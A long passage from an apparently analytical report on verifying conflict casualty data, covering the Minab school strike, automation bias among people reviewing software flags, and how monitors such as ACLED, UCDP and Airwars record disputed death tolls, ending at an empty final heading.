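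All three outlets reported that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. The school had once been part of the military site, and satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. One record therefore classed the building as military while another contained evidence that it was not, and nobody compared them in time.

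There were other chances to catch the error. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that commanders set aside the targeting platform's alerts about old data to move quickly. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials said nobody from such a team had reviewed the site.

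The evidence about AI's role is thinner. Lawfare describes speculation that Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model for government, had contributed to the strike. The speculation arose after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department days earlier. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials, that investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays the account that some staff relied heavily on Maven, a military system made by Palantir, and expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This does not mean that AI chose the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

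Palantir has an obvious interest in that answer, and military officials may have one in blaming software. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, AI's role remains unproven. The Lawfare article argues that the main fault lay in the Defense Department's process for choosing targets, whether or not it involved AI.

Several proposed remedies detect contradictions automatically. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a suggestion to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to people for review. Palantir has reportedly added a function to Maven that flags inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg it had already found some. Nobody has published the function's rate of false alarms or missed errors.

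### Provenance, independent checks and "not verified"

Provenance records, such as content credentials, travel with a file and document its origin and any edits. Alimardani and Rigot want cameras and editing software to create these records by default, and platforms to preserve them in uploaded files instead of stripping them out. Credentials might have helped Kouchari show that his edits had not changed the scene. A requirement for credentials at picture agencies, which anlen and Alimardani suggest, might also have exposed the unlabelled images from the Revolutionary Guards platform.

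Like hashes, these records can show that nobody has changed a file, but not that the scene was unstaged or the caption true. Few images carry them, so a missing record is not a sign of fakery. A record can also endanger the person who filmed. During the January crackdown, Iranian guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses encrypt their material and control the identifying data attached to it. Witnesses who remove that data to stay safe give reviewers less to check, so accepting only fully documented files would exclude some of the people in the most danger.

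Independent checks work best when they could fail for different reasons. Two detectors may both misjudge a blurred background, but a comparison with stock footage of the café does not depend on either detector. A second camera provided the useful check in Niloofar Square, and the remains of the missile provided it in Minab. For a flag-raising video, a reviewer could look for later footage of Ukrainian troops in the same village. A monitor can use detector scores to help decide which clips to examine first, but should not delete a report or call it fake because of a score alone.

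Checks take time, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that deniers need only an "interval of doubt" before the truth is established. In the meantime, a monitor can publish "not verified", which commits it to neither side. ISW similarly distinguishes "suspected" from "assessed" AI-altered footage. The label can still help a denier if it stays up indefinitely or readers take it to mean "probably false", so the monitor should explain why it applies. For the photograph of the graves, a monitor could have written: "We have not yet confirmed the location. We have found no evidence that the image is AI-made."

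## When reviewers trust the software too much or too little

Unconfirmed accounts of the Minab strike describe staff who relied too heavily on Maven and commanders who set its alerts aside. People who review contradiction flags can make the same two mistakes.

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong flag, for instance by recording a dispute between reports of "at least 4" and 11 dead in Talmira, even though the two figures are compatible. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking a contradiction because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct output, as when a reviewer who has just dismissed ten false flags also dismisses a correct one about the clinic and the bakery.

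In the notation used for thresholds, errors of commission raise *w*, the share of false flags that reviewers confirm, which lowers final precision. Aversion lowers *c*, the share of real flags that they confirm. Errors of omission change neither number, because they concern events the software didn't flag.

### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

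In most rounds, people gave a first answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the control rounds, people got no advice and moved straight on.

People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, people with a moderate amount 25%, and people with the most 16%. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These estimates measure willingness to defer and are a poor guide to error, because a changed answer may correct a mistake as easily as create one. The average participant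 also had good reason to take advice, having got only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, scarcely better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

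| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all analysed trials | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all analysed trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are higher mainly because they count only the trials with wrong advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, which leaves roughly 796 trials for the public, with 143 errors (18%), and roughly 258 for the cadets, with 20 errors (8%). Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and people's background in and attitudes to AI, but this changed the rates very little.

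The same arithmetic makes the figures for rejected advice hard to believe. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, people rejected it around 90% of the time. The paper describes counting only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals are close to what one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included. The rejections therefore probably include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so correct advice would often have matched their first answer. Counting these cases as rejections may largely explain why the paper found aversion far more common than automation bias.

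The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but the experiment cannot show that their training caused it, because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, tested in 2025. The public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and got only 52% of the practice aircraft right. One result does suggest that the cadets used good judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, while this description made little difference to the matched public sample.

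Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only right after receiving a recommendation. In the control rounds, the adviser gave no recommendation and participants could not revise their answers. Measuring omissions would require rounds in which the system fails to warn of a problem and the participant can still act on it.

### From aircraft to conflicting reports

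The aircraft task partly resembles a reviewer's first look at a flag. In both, a person chooses quickly between two answers, using incomplete evidence and advice from a system that is sometimes wrong. The task is much less like the investigation that may follow. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and in the easier rounds the picture contained the answer. In an investigation, two conflicting death tolls may both be wrong, or both be right because they count different people. Participants also couldn't telephone a hospital or look for an earlier copy of a photograph, as a reviewer can.

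Participants also answered before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the flag before reading the reports. People tend to rely less on advice that arrives after they have made their own judgement, so reviewers might accept wrong flags more often than the participants accepted wrong advice. But reviewers have minutes instead of seconds and usually know their subject, which could help them catch wrong flags. Because of these differences, a team that wants to know its own error rate will have to measure it rather than infer it from the participants' results.

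### Missing what the software did not flag

An experiment with programmers comes closer to measuring omissions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. A passed check is much like an unflagged event, since both suggest that all is well without proving it.

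The participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. A monitoring team could therefore learn more from how long reviewers spend on an event than from how confident they feel, although some events take longer because they are harder.

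People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target among other items. They missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were not reliably worse at telling them from other items, but they were much more reluctant to report one. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

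For a monitor, this matters most when reviewers read unflagged material. In the invented example, only 0.7% of the unflagged events contained a contradiction, a lower rate than for the targets in most of these experiments. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the contradictions in a random sample of unflagged events, the team's estimate of what the software had missed would be 30% too low. It is uncertain how far the effect applies to conflict monitoring, because the experiments mostly used letters, luggage and medical scans, and comparing two reports takes longer.

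Adding reviewers may not help if rarity has the same effect on all of them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each of three people misses a target with probability *m*, and they err independently, the majority misses it with probability

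*m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*).

Voting lowers the miss rate to about 22% when *m* is 30%, but raises it to about 65% when *m* is 60%. A majority vote is therefore a poor safeguard for contradictions that most reviewers would overlook on their own.

### False alarms and rejected flags

Reviewers who see many false flags may start to dismiss real ones. In some fields, a far smaller share of flags is real than in the invented team's case. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large computer security operation in which about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that hospital staff overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%.

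A high override rate does not prove aversion, because staff may have been right to override the alerts. At one medical centre in the same review, 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant, so a doctor who overrode nine in ten could have been making good decisions. The centre redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted it more readily. To detect aversion, a monitor would have to recheck a sample of rejected flags and count how many were real contradictions.

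There is better evidence that false alarms change how people behave. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and others switched alarms off. In a British study described by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. These were self-reports, and busy wards may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

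Research on drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to warnings, and others in which false alarms made little difference. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A contradiction detector with many false flags might similarly make reviewers more alert to contradictions it misses, but they might also dismiss correct flags.

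The American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988, a grave example of people rejecting a correct output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. Kahn and colleagues' brief account does not establish whether the crew distrusted the system or misread it, and the two problems need different remedies. They also do not attribute the error to earlier false alarms.

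More trust in the automated system would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. Errors by the automated identification system and an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings both contributed, so less trust in the system would have helped the Patriot crews.

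### Time pressure and accurate software

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their overall performance, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct judgement of their own with a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

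The influence of advice on a number has a simple measure:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If a reviewer first puts a death toll at 10, the software suggests 30 and the reviewer settles on 16, the weight given to the advice is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, which is about the average in earlier research on advice. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Moving part of the way towards advice is often sensible when estimating a percentage, but it is a poor way to settle a contradiction. A compromise of 20 between the 11 and 30 deaths reported in Talmira would be a toll that no source had given.

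Accurate software creates a different problem, because checking it rarely turns up mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their programming experiment. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that the caution a failure produces may not last long.

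None of this is a reason to prefer worse software. At the high threshold in the invented example, the software raised 288 false flags instead of 960. If reviewers then trusted it so much that they confirmed 18% of the false flags instead of 5%, they would wrongly confirm about 52, compared with 48 before. This extra trust would cancel the gain in precision but do little further harm, and the team would still save more than half of its review time. But fewer flags would leave more contradictions for reviewers to find unaided.

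### Judging before seeing the flag

A team can ask reviewers to reach their own view before they see the software's. Earlier studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that doctors reading medical images rely too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appear at the start instead of after a first decision. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of experts scoring brief awakenings in sleep recordings, found benefits when the AI was used as a later quality check, though some experts still accepted its false positives.

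Deciding before seeing the software's advice does not always stop people from following it when it is wrong. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and the public sample still followed it in about 18% of the trials where it was wrong.

Full concealment also takes a lot of time. Reviewers who know that every pair of reports they see was flagged already know the software's result, so a team would have to mix in unflagged pairs. Adding an equal number would double the hypothetical team's review time from 87 hours to 173. A faster method is to show reviewers the two reports without highlighting, ask what each one claims, and only then reveal the score and the passages the software marked as conflicting. A team could keep full concealment for a sample of flags, or for disputes about who carried out an attack.

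Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on how much work each answer takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An interface that lets reviewers confirm a flag with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would encourage errors of commission. A team that wants reasons should ask for them for both confirmations and rejections.

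### Showing both sides and explaining the flag

Software could also present the case for and against a contradiction instead of a single verdict, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing both answers did little to help people when the model's first answer was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on the 76 questions the model had got wrong, which could have been chance, compared with 17.4 points on the 46 it had answered correctly.

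Showing people two options may also keep them from considering others. In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with AI teammates, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI responses. This worked well in the quiz, where the teams got 81.7% right and people alone got little more than a third. But when the software flags a contradiction between 30 deaths and 11, the 30 may include the wounded. A reviewer asked only to choose between the two figures could miss this, so the form should include options such as "both can be true", "different events" and "cannot tell".

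Studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, but that they have the opposite effect when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. If the software explains a contradiction flag by saying "the ministry's word can also mean captured", a reviewer can check this against the original statement in seconds. "The human rights group is generally more reliable" would take hours to check and could persuade a reviewer without providing any new evidence. Software should therefore quote the two passages, link to the originals and show exactly where they differ.

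A clear explanation may mainly make people more confident. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to check an AI agent's work. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Seven of eight Wikipedia editors also felt more confident with CLAIRE, but this is similarly weak evidence that they judged its flags well. None of these experiments used conflicting war reports, so a team should test its explanations on flags that it already knows to be wrong.

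### Planted items and unflagged events

Airport X-ray systems insert false images of weapons or explosives into scans of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. This method could counter the effect of rarity. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters. In one experiment, the students found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones, and 68.0% when they did not. False alarms did not increase.

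The planted items have to resemble what people might miss. When students searched for both a T and an O but only one of the letters was planted, they got no better at finding the other. If a monitor planted only altered death tolls, its reviewers might therefore get no better at catching disputes over who carried out an attack. The monitor would also need to plant contradictions about places, dates, weapons and perpetrators, and have a reliable way to keep them all out of the published data. The students in that experiment saw one planted item for every three real ones. At the same rate, a check of 500 unflagged events would need about 167 planted ones, which would add about 11 hours of review at four minutes each.

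Feedback to reviewers needs care, because Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told after every item whether they were right were more reluctant to report rare targets. This was probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Planted items seem to work by making targets appear more common.

Epping and colleagues tested this on a commercial platform where 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. Only 20% of the images that needed labels showed a cancerous cell. When half of the test images with feedback showed one, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. That would help a team that fears omissions but hurt one that already confirms too many false flags.

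The same experiment suggests an easier improvement. When only 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine people who answered yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups gave probabilities, and the researchers used answers to the test images to correct both each person's probabilities and the group's. These groups missed about 9% and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. A monitor could ask reviewers how likely a contradiction is and correct their answers in the same way, if it had enough settled cases.

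Planted items test whether reviewers notice the kinds of contradiction the team thought of, but only reading unflagged events can uncover kinds that nobody expected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Ordinary review of unflagged cases could find types of error that the AI could not detect, even when the simulation assumed that the AI caught every error of the types it could. Flagged cases in the simulation received no ordinary review, a weakness that a conflict monitor could easily copy. A reviewer who settles the flagged dispute over Talmira's death toll might then never notice that the reports also disagree about a clinic and a bakery. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they show how such a system could fail but not how often it would.

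### Rotation and training

Moving staff between tasks is a plausible remedy, but there is little direct evidence for it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A change of task might restore attention, but they did not test rotation, and a reviewer moved from Syria to Sudan would lack the local knowledge that makes a second opinion valuable. Short breaks, or a switch to another task in the same region, would avoid that problem. Becker and colleagues suggest using results on planted items to decide when somebody needs a break.

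More evidence supports training, but much of it comes from comparing people who already differed. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than familiarity with AI tools. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent mistakes and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects cause and effect, a brief introduction to AI could even make beginners too trusting.

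Showing people their own mistakes may work better than general warnings. Between the two rounds of the programming experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of the silent mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, while their confidence barely changed. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

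The case for human review also depends on whether reviewers are better at the task than the software. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better. Today's models are far stronger than those in the experiments, so software may already be better than most reviewers at noticing that two passages conflict, or may soon be. A team could test this by scoring both on the same settled cases. If the software scores higher, the team could move reviewers' hours to tracing sources and establishing what happened.

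## Recording and publishing a disputed event

A careful review may still end with several figures and no sure way to choose between them. Suppose an explosion hits a market in Orlesh, a town in the same invented country as Talmira. A reporter at the scene counts 7 bodies, the hospital lists 12 dead the next morning, and a day later a rebel spokesman claims 30. The hospital and the spokesman blame a government air strike, while the defence ministry blames a rebel rocket.

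The team could publish a single death toll, which is easy to add up but hides the disagreement. A range of 7 to 30 shows the disagreement but not which figure has the best evidence. Attributing each toll to its source gives readers the most information but is hard to fit into a column of numbers. A "disputed" label warns readers but needs a note to explain the dispute. The team could also withhold the event until it knows more, but a yearly total would then count it as zero deaths, which is lower than any source reported.

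### How monitors choose a figure

Under the codebook now in force, ACLED records the lowest reported death toll until a more reliable or corroborated one becomes available, so researchers have to judge when a better figure should replace it. ACLED's guidance to users seems to describe two steps, first choosing the sources and then choosing among their figures. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), a page last updated in May 2024, refers to "the most reliable possible sources" and calls for the most conservative estimate when reports differ. The guidance appears to have stayed consistent, because ACLED had already published both phrases together in January 2023, two months before it told users that it coded the lowest number available when death tolls conflicted (ACLED, 2023).

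ACLED tries to mention disputes in a free-text notes column, but it publishes no ranges. It concedes that its method may underestimate deaths, but argues that a cautious best estimate is better than "entirely arbitrary ranges built on assumptions". That objection is fair for guessed ranges but weaker for Orlesh, where the lowest and highest figures both come from identifiable sources.

UCDP publishes three estimates for each event. According to Högbladh, the low estimate is the most conservative one in the sources, the best estimate is the most reliable, and the high estimate is the highest that UCDP considers reliable. Coders leave out claims they find unreasonable, so the range can be narrower than the actual disagreement between sources. One column names the original informant, such as the police or a rebel spokesman, but the data doesn't list a separate source for each estimate. UCDP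 includes doubtful events in its monthly feed, marked as under review, and limits the yearly release to events that coders have cleared.

Airwars publishes a range for the number of deaths and grades the evidence separately. In its general system, Airwars calls an incident "confirmed" if a belligerent has accepted responsibility, "fair" if two or more credible sources reported it and the belligerent was probably active nearby, and "weak" if only one source reported it. A government can therefore keep an incident out of the top grade by denying responsibility. When an allegation later proves wrong, Airwars can regrade the incident as "discounted", so readers can still see that it was alleged.

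These grades rate a whole incident, whereas the NATO scale rates each report. Their meaning also varies between wars. For Ukraine, Airwars grades an incident as fair if all sources agree on who was responsible, and as contested if they do not. For Israeli and Palestinian forces, Airwars has a separate status for who carried out the strike, in which "contested" can mean that sources blame both sides or that no source blames anyone. Software that combined the archives by grade would mix these meanings.

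GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* describes an automated service, still in beta, that uses AI to code events from GDELT's stream of news articles. The service follows ACLED's categories and displays an ACLED badge, but departs from ACLED's rule for deaths by recording the best-supported figure, "not automatically the lowest". It puts disputes in a notes field. Each event also has an AI confidence score between 0 and 1, with lower scores for ambiguous or indirect sources. A clearly written but false article could presumably get a high score.

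Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity that counts casualties from explosive weapons, uses the source with the most detail or the most recent casualty figures, and does not record vague numbers such as "several". In Orlesh, the hospital's list has the most detail, but the spokesman's claim is the most recent.

| Monitor | Probable record for Orlesh |
|---|---|
| ACLED | 7 deaths, or 12 if researchers judge the hospital more reliable |
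| UCDP | Low 7, best 12, high 12 or 30 |
| Airwars | 7 to 30 deaths, responsibility contested |
| GDELT Cloud | 12 deaths, with a note on the dispute and a confidence score |
| AOAV | 12 or 30 deaths |

ACLED and UCDP can record different death counts even from a single report. If the only source says that "dozens" died, ACLED records 12 deaths and UCDP records 24. For "hundreds", the figures are 100 and 200. If a report mentions only "casualties", ACLED records no deaths, because everyone might have survived. The rebel channel's "30 casualties" in Talmira would therefore add nothing to ACLED's total, while the foreign site's mistranslation of the same sentence would add 30 if it were the only source.

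### From one event to a yearly total

Suppose that 200 events in one year each have the same three disputed tolls, 7, 12 and 30, and that another 3,000 people died in undisputed events.

| Rule for disputed events | Deaths in disputed events | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold them | 0 | 3,000 |
| Use the lowest toll | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Use the middle toll | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| Use the highest toll | 6,000 | 9,000 |

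A monitor that switched from the lowest toll to the middle one at New Year would report a 23% rise in deaths even if the violence had not changed. The choice of rule can matter this much in practice. For the first four years of the air campaign in Yemen, the Yemen Data Project gives a minimum of 19,511 air strikes and an unverified maximum of 45,563, more than twice as many. Its more conservative unit is the air raid, which may include many strikes on one place within about an hour.

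Adding up all the low figures and all the high figures usually gives too wide a range for the total. Suppose the lowest toll is right for 30% of the disputed events, the middle one for 60% and the highest for 10%. The average is then

0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 12.3 deaths per event,

or 2,460 for all 200. If the errors are independent, the true total has about a 95% chance of being within 175 of that figure, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. The sum of the extremes, 1,400 to 6,000, is far wider.

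But the errors probably aren't independent. If the same spokesman always supplied the highest toll, he may have exaggerated every time, or he may have had access to places reporters couldn't reach. In the second case, the total could be close to 6,000. A team that publishes a range for the year should therefore explain how it combined the events.

### The dispute over Mexico

Researchers from ACLED used Mexico in 2021 to argue that datasets can hide violence. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths there that year, more than 81% of the violent deaths it recorded in the country. The researchers reported that UCDP's event data had only 28. They thought the gap arose because anonymous gangs do much of the killing for the cartels, and journalists risk their lives by naming them. A dataset that requires a named perpetrator will miss such deaths. More generally, they argued that fixed definitions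 exclude violence when it changes form.

Öberg replied that the 28 deaths were only those in UCDP's category of one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by an organised group. UCDP counts civilians who die in fighting between armed groups in other categories. Across non-state conflict and one-sided violence, it recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It classed 110 of the dead as civilians, 262 as gang members, and the rest as "unknown" because the sources did not identify them. ACLED's figures imply a total of about 8,320 deaths, less than half of UCDP's.

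Öberg is right that the deaths were not missing. The critics' article put the 28 deaths at 0.15% of UCDP's total for Mexico, which implies a total of nearly 19,000. But UCDP's codebook partly supports the critics' point about anonymous killers. A group without an announced name qualifies only when it fights another group of the same kind, so if such a gang murders a shopkeeper, the death does not count as one-sided violence.

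ACLED's definition of a civilian may also explain part of the gap. ACLED can count people who are normally armed as civilians if they are unarmed when attacked, such as off-duty soldiers at home or captured fighters killed in prison. By the same logic, a cartel member shot at his front door might be a civilian in ACLED's data and "unknown" in UCDP's. Neither dataset provides a reliable count of the uninvolved bystanders killed in Mexico. UCDP's "unknown" category shows the uncertainty more openly, but only to users who read that column. Anyone who adds up the civilian column alone will get 110 and may mistake it for the full number.

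*The uncounted dead* makes a separate criticism, that UCDP's rules favour official accounts because they lead coders to treat civilians killed by government shelling and air strikes as incidental victims of battle. UCDP's codebook does class imprecise bombing during a conflict as part of the fighting unless reports or context make clear that the attacker meant to hit civilians. The 11 people killed at the bakery in Talmira would therefore count as civilian deaths in the war between government and rebels. Recording them under one-sided violence would require evidence of intent, most of which the government controls.

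Casualty recorders have several ways to decide whether a victim was a civilian when sources disagree. Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* lists publishing a range, following the majority of sources, preferring certain sources, and discussing the case as a team. Following the majority is the riskiest unless the recorder first removes copied reports.

### Reading ACLED's figures for Sudan

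In its guidance on Sudan's civil war, ACLED tells readers to treat its death tolls as a conservative minimum. It counts only deaths that sources report as the direct result of a specific violent incident, so it leaves out people who died of hunger or lack of medical care. Journalists also have little access to much of the country, and communications often fail. In May 2024 the US special envoy cited far higher estimates of up to 150,000 dead.

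ACLED attributes such gaps mainly to the difference in scope, but scope explains some gaps better than others. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that 61,000 people died of all causes in Khartoum state during the first 14 months of the war, over 26,000 of them from violence. The figure for violent deaths excludes hunger and disease, yet it exceeds ACLED's count for the whole country over the same period. Unless the estimate is much too high, ACLED must be missing many violent deaths. This is probably partly because ACLED only counts deaths it can tie to a specific incident, which excludes killings that nobody reported.

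ACLED sometimes relaxes that rule. Its *5 September 2024 Update* (2024) explains how ACLED added findings from a Human Rights Watch investigation of mass killings in West Darfur in 2023. The investigation reported 2,600 deaths during the main period of violence. ACLED had already recorded 765 of them and could link another 1,112 to specific events. It spread the remaining 723 across 34 clashes and attacks from the same period, an average of about 21 each. ACLED also added 800 deaths from a later attack in Ardamata, bringing the total added to 2,635.

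Spreading the deaths this way makes the regional total more complete but the count for each event less reliable. Some of the 34 events may have caused no deaths and others a hundred. ACLED left out an intelligence estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 killed in the city of El Geneina because it could not attach the figure to particular events or verify it. That is consistent with its rules, but a reader who sees only the resulting total cannot tell how much higher the other estimate was.

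### Corrections

Such corrections can be large. In June 2025, ACLED added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its data on the war in Ukraine, going back to February 2022. A new source for Myanmar added more than 15,000 events and 13,000 deaths. For Sudan, ACLED's *Data update* (2025) reports that a single partner contributed 1,274 more events, 475 corrected events and 1,454 deaths.

When ACLED changes an event, the new details overwrite the old ones under the same identifier. ACLED timestamps each record and publishes a list of deleted events, so users can update their copies. But the timestamp shows only when ACLED uploaded the current version. If the toll for Orlesh rose from 7 to 12, somebody who downloaded the data afterwards would see only the 12, unless the notes mentioned the change. UCDP also keeps an event's identifier when it revises the details, but it publishes numbered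 versions of the whole dataset. Users can compare two versions and see what changed, though not always why. For instance, UCDP does not publish its records of how analysts interpret vague death tolls.

### What an audit record should hold

A monitor needs its own record of how it reached each decision. The table shows what one might contain for Orlesh.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Flag | 14 June: software version 3.2 gave "7 bodies" and "30 killed" a score of 0.91; threshold 0.70 |
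| Evidence seen | Saved copies of the four statements and the hospital's list of 12 names; no satellite image available |
| Decision | Real contradiction; low 7, best 12, high 30; attacker disputed |
| Reason | The reporter left before rescuers had cleared the market; the spokesman gave no basis for his figure |
| Later corrections | 2 August: best estimate raised from 12 to 14 after two of the wounded died; 12 kept in the history |

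The evidence entry should list what the reviewer saw, including searches that found nothing. If a photograph later contradicts the decision, the team can tell whether the reviewer overlooked it or never had it. The recorded reason for the decision matters when a source loses credibility. If a hospital's director admits to inventing names, the team can search for every decision that relied on that hospital's lists.

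Rejected flags need the same record so the team can recheck a sample later. Judgements that reviewers made before seeing the software's score are also worth saving.

Two minutes of paperwork for each of the 1,300 flags in the earlier example would add 43 hours to the 87 hours of review. To save time, software can fill in the flag and save the sources automatically. Reviewers can pick a standard reason for routine cases and write a fuller one for disputes over who carried out an attack.

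The public version may have to omit the identities of some sources. ACLED lets certain local sources remain anonymous, and publishing who supplied each piece of information could endanger them. A monitor can still publish the competing figures, the type of source behind each one and the reason for its choice. Airwars puts each incident through at least three rounds of review and publishes the codebook for the values it assigns.

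### How a deleted disagreement misleads a model

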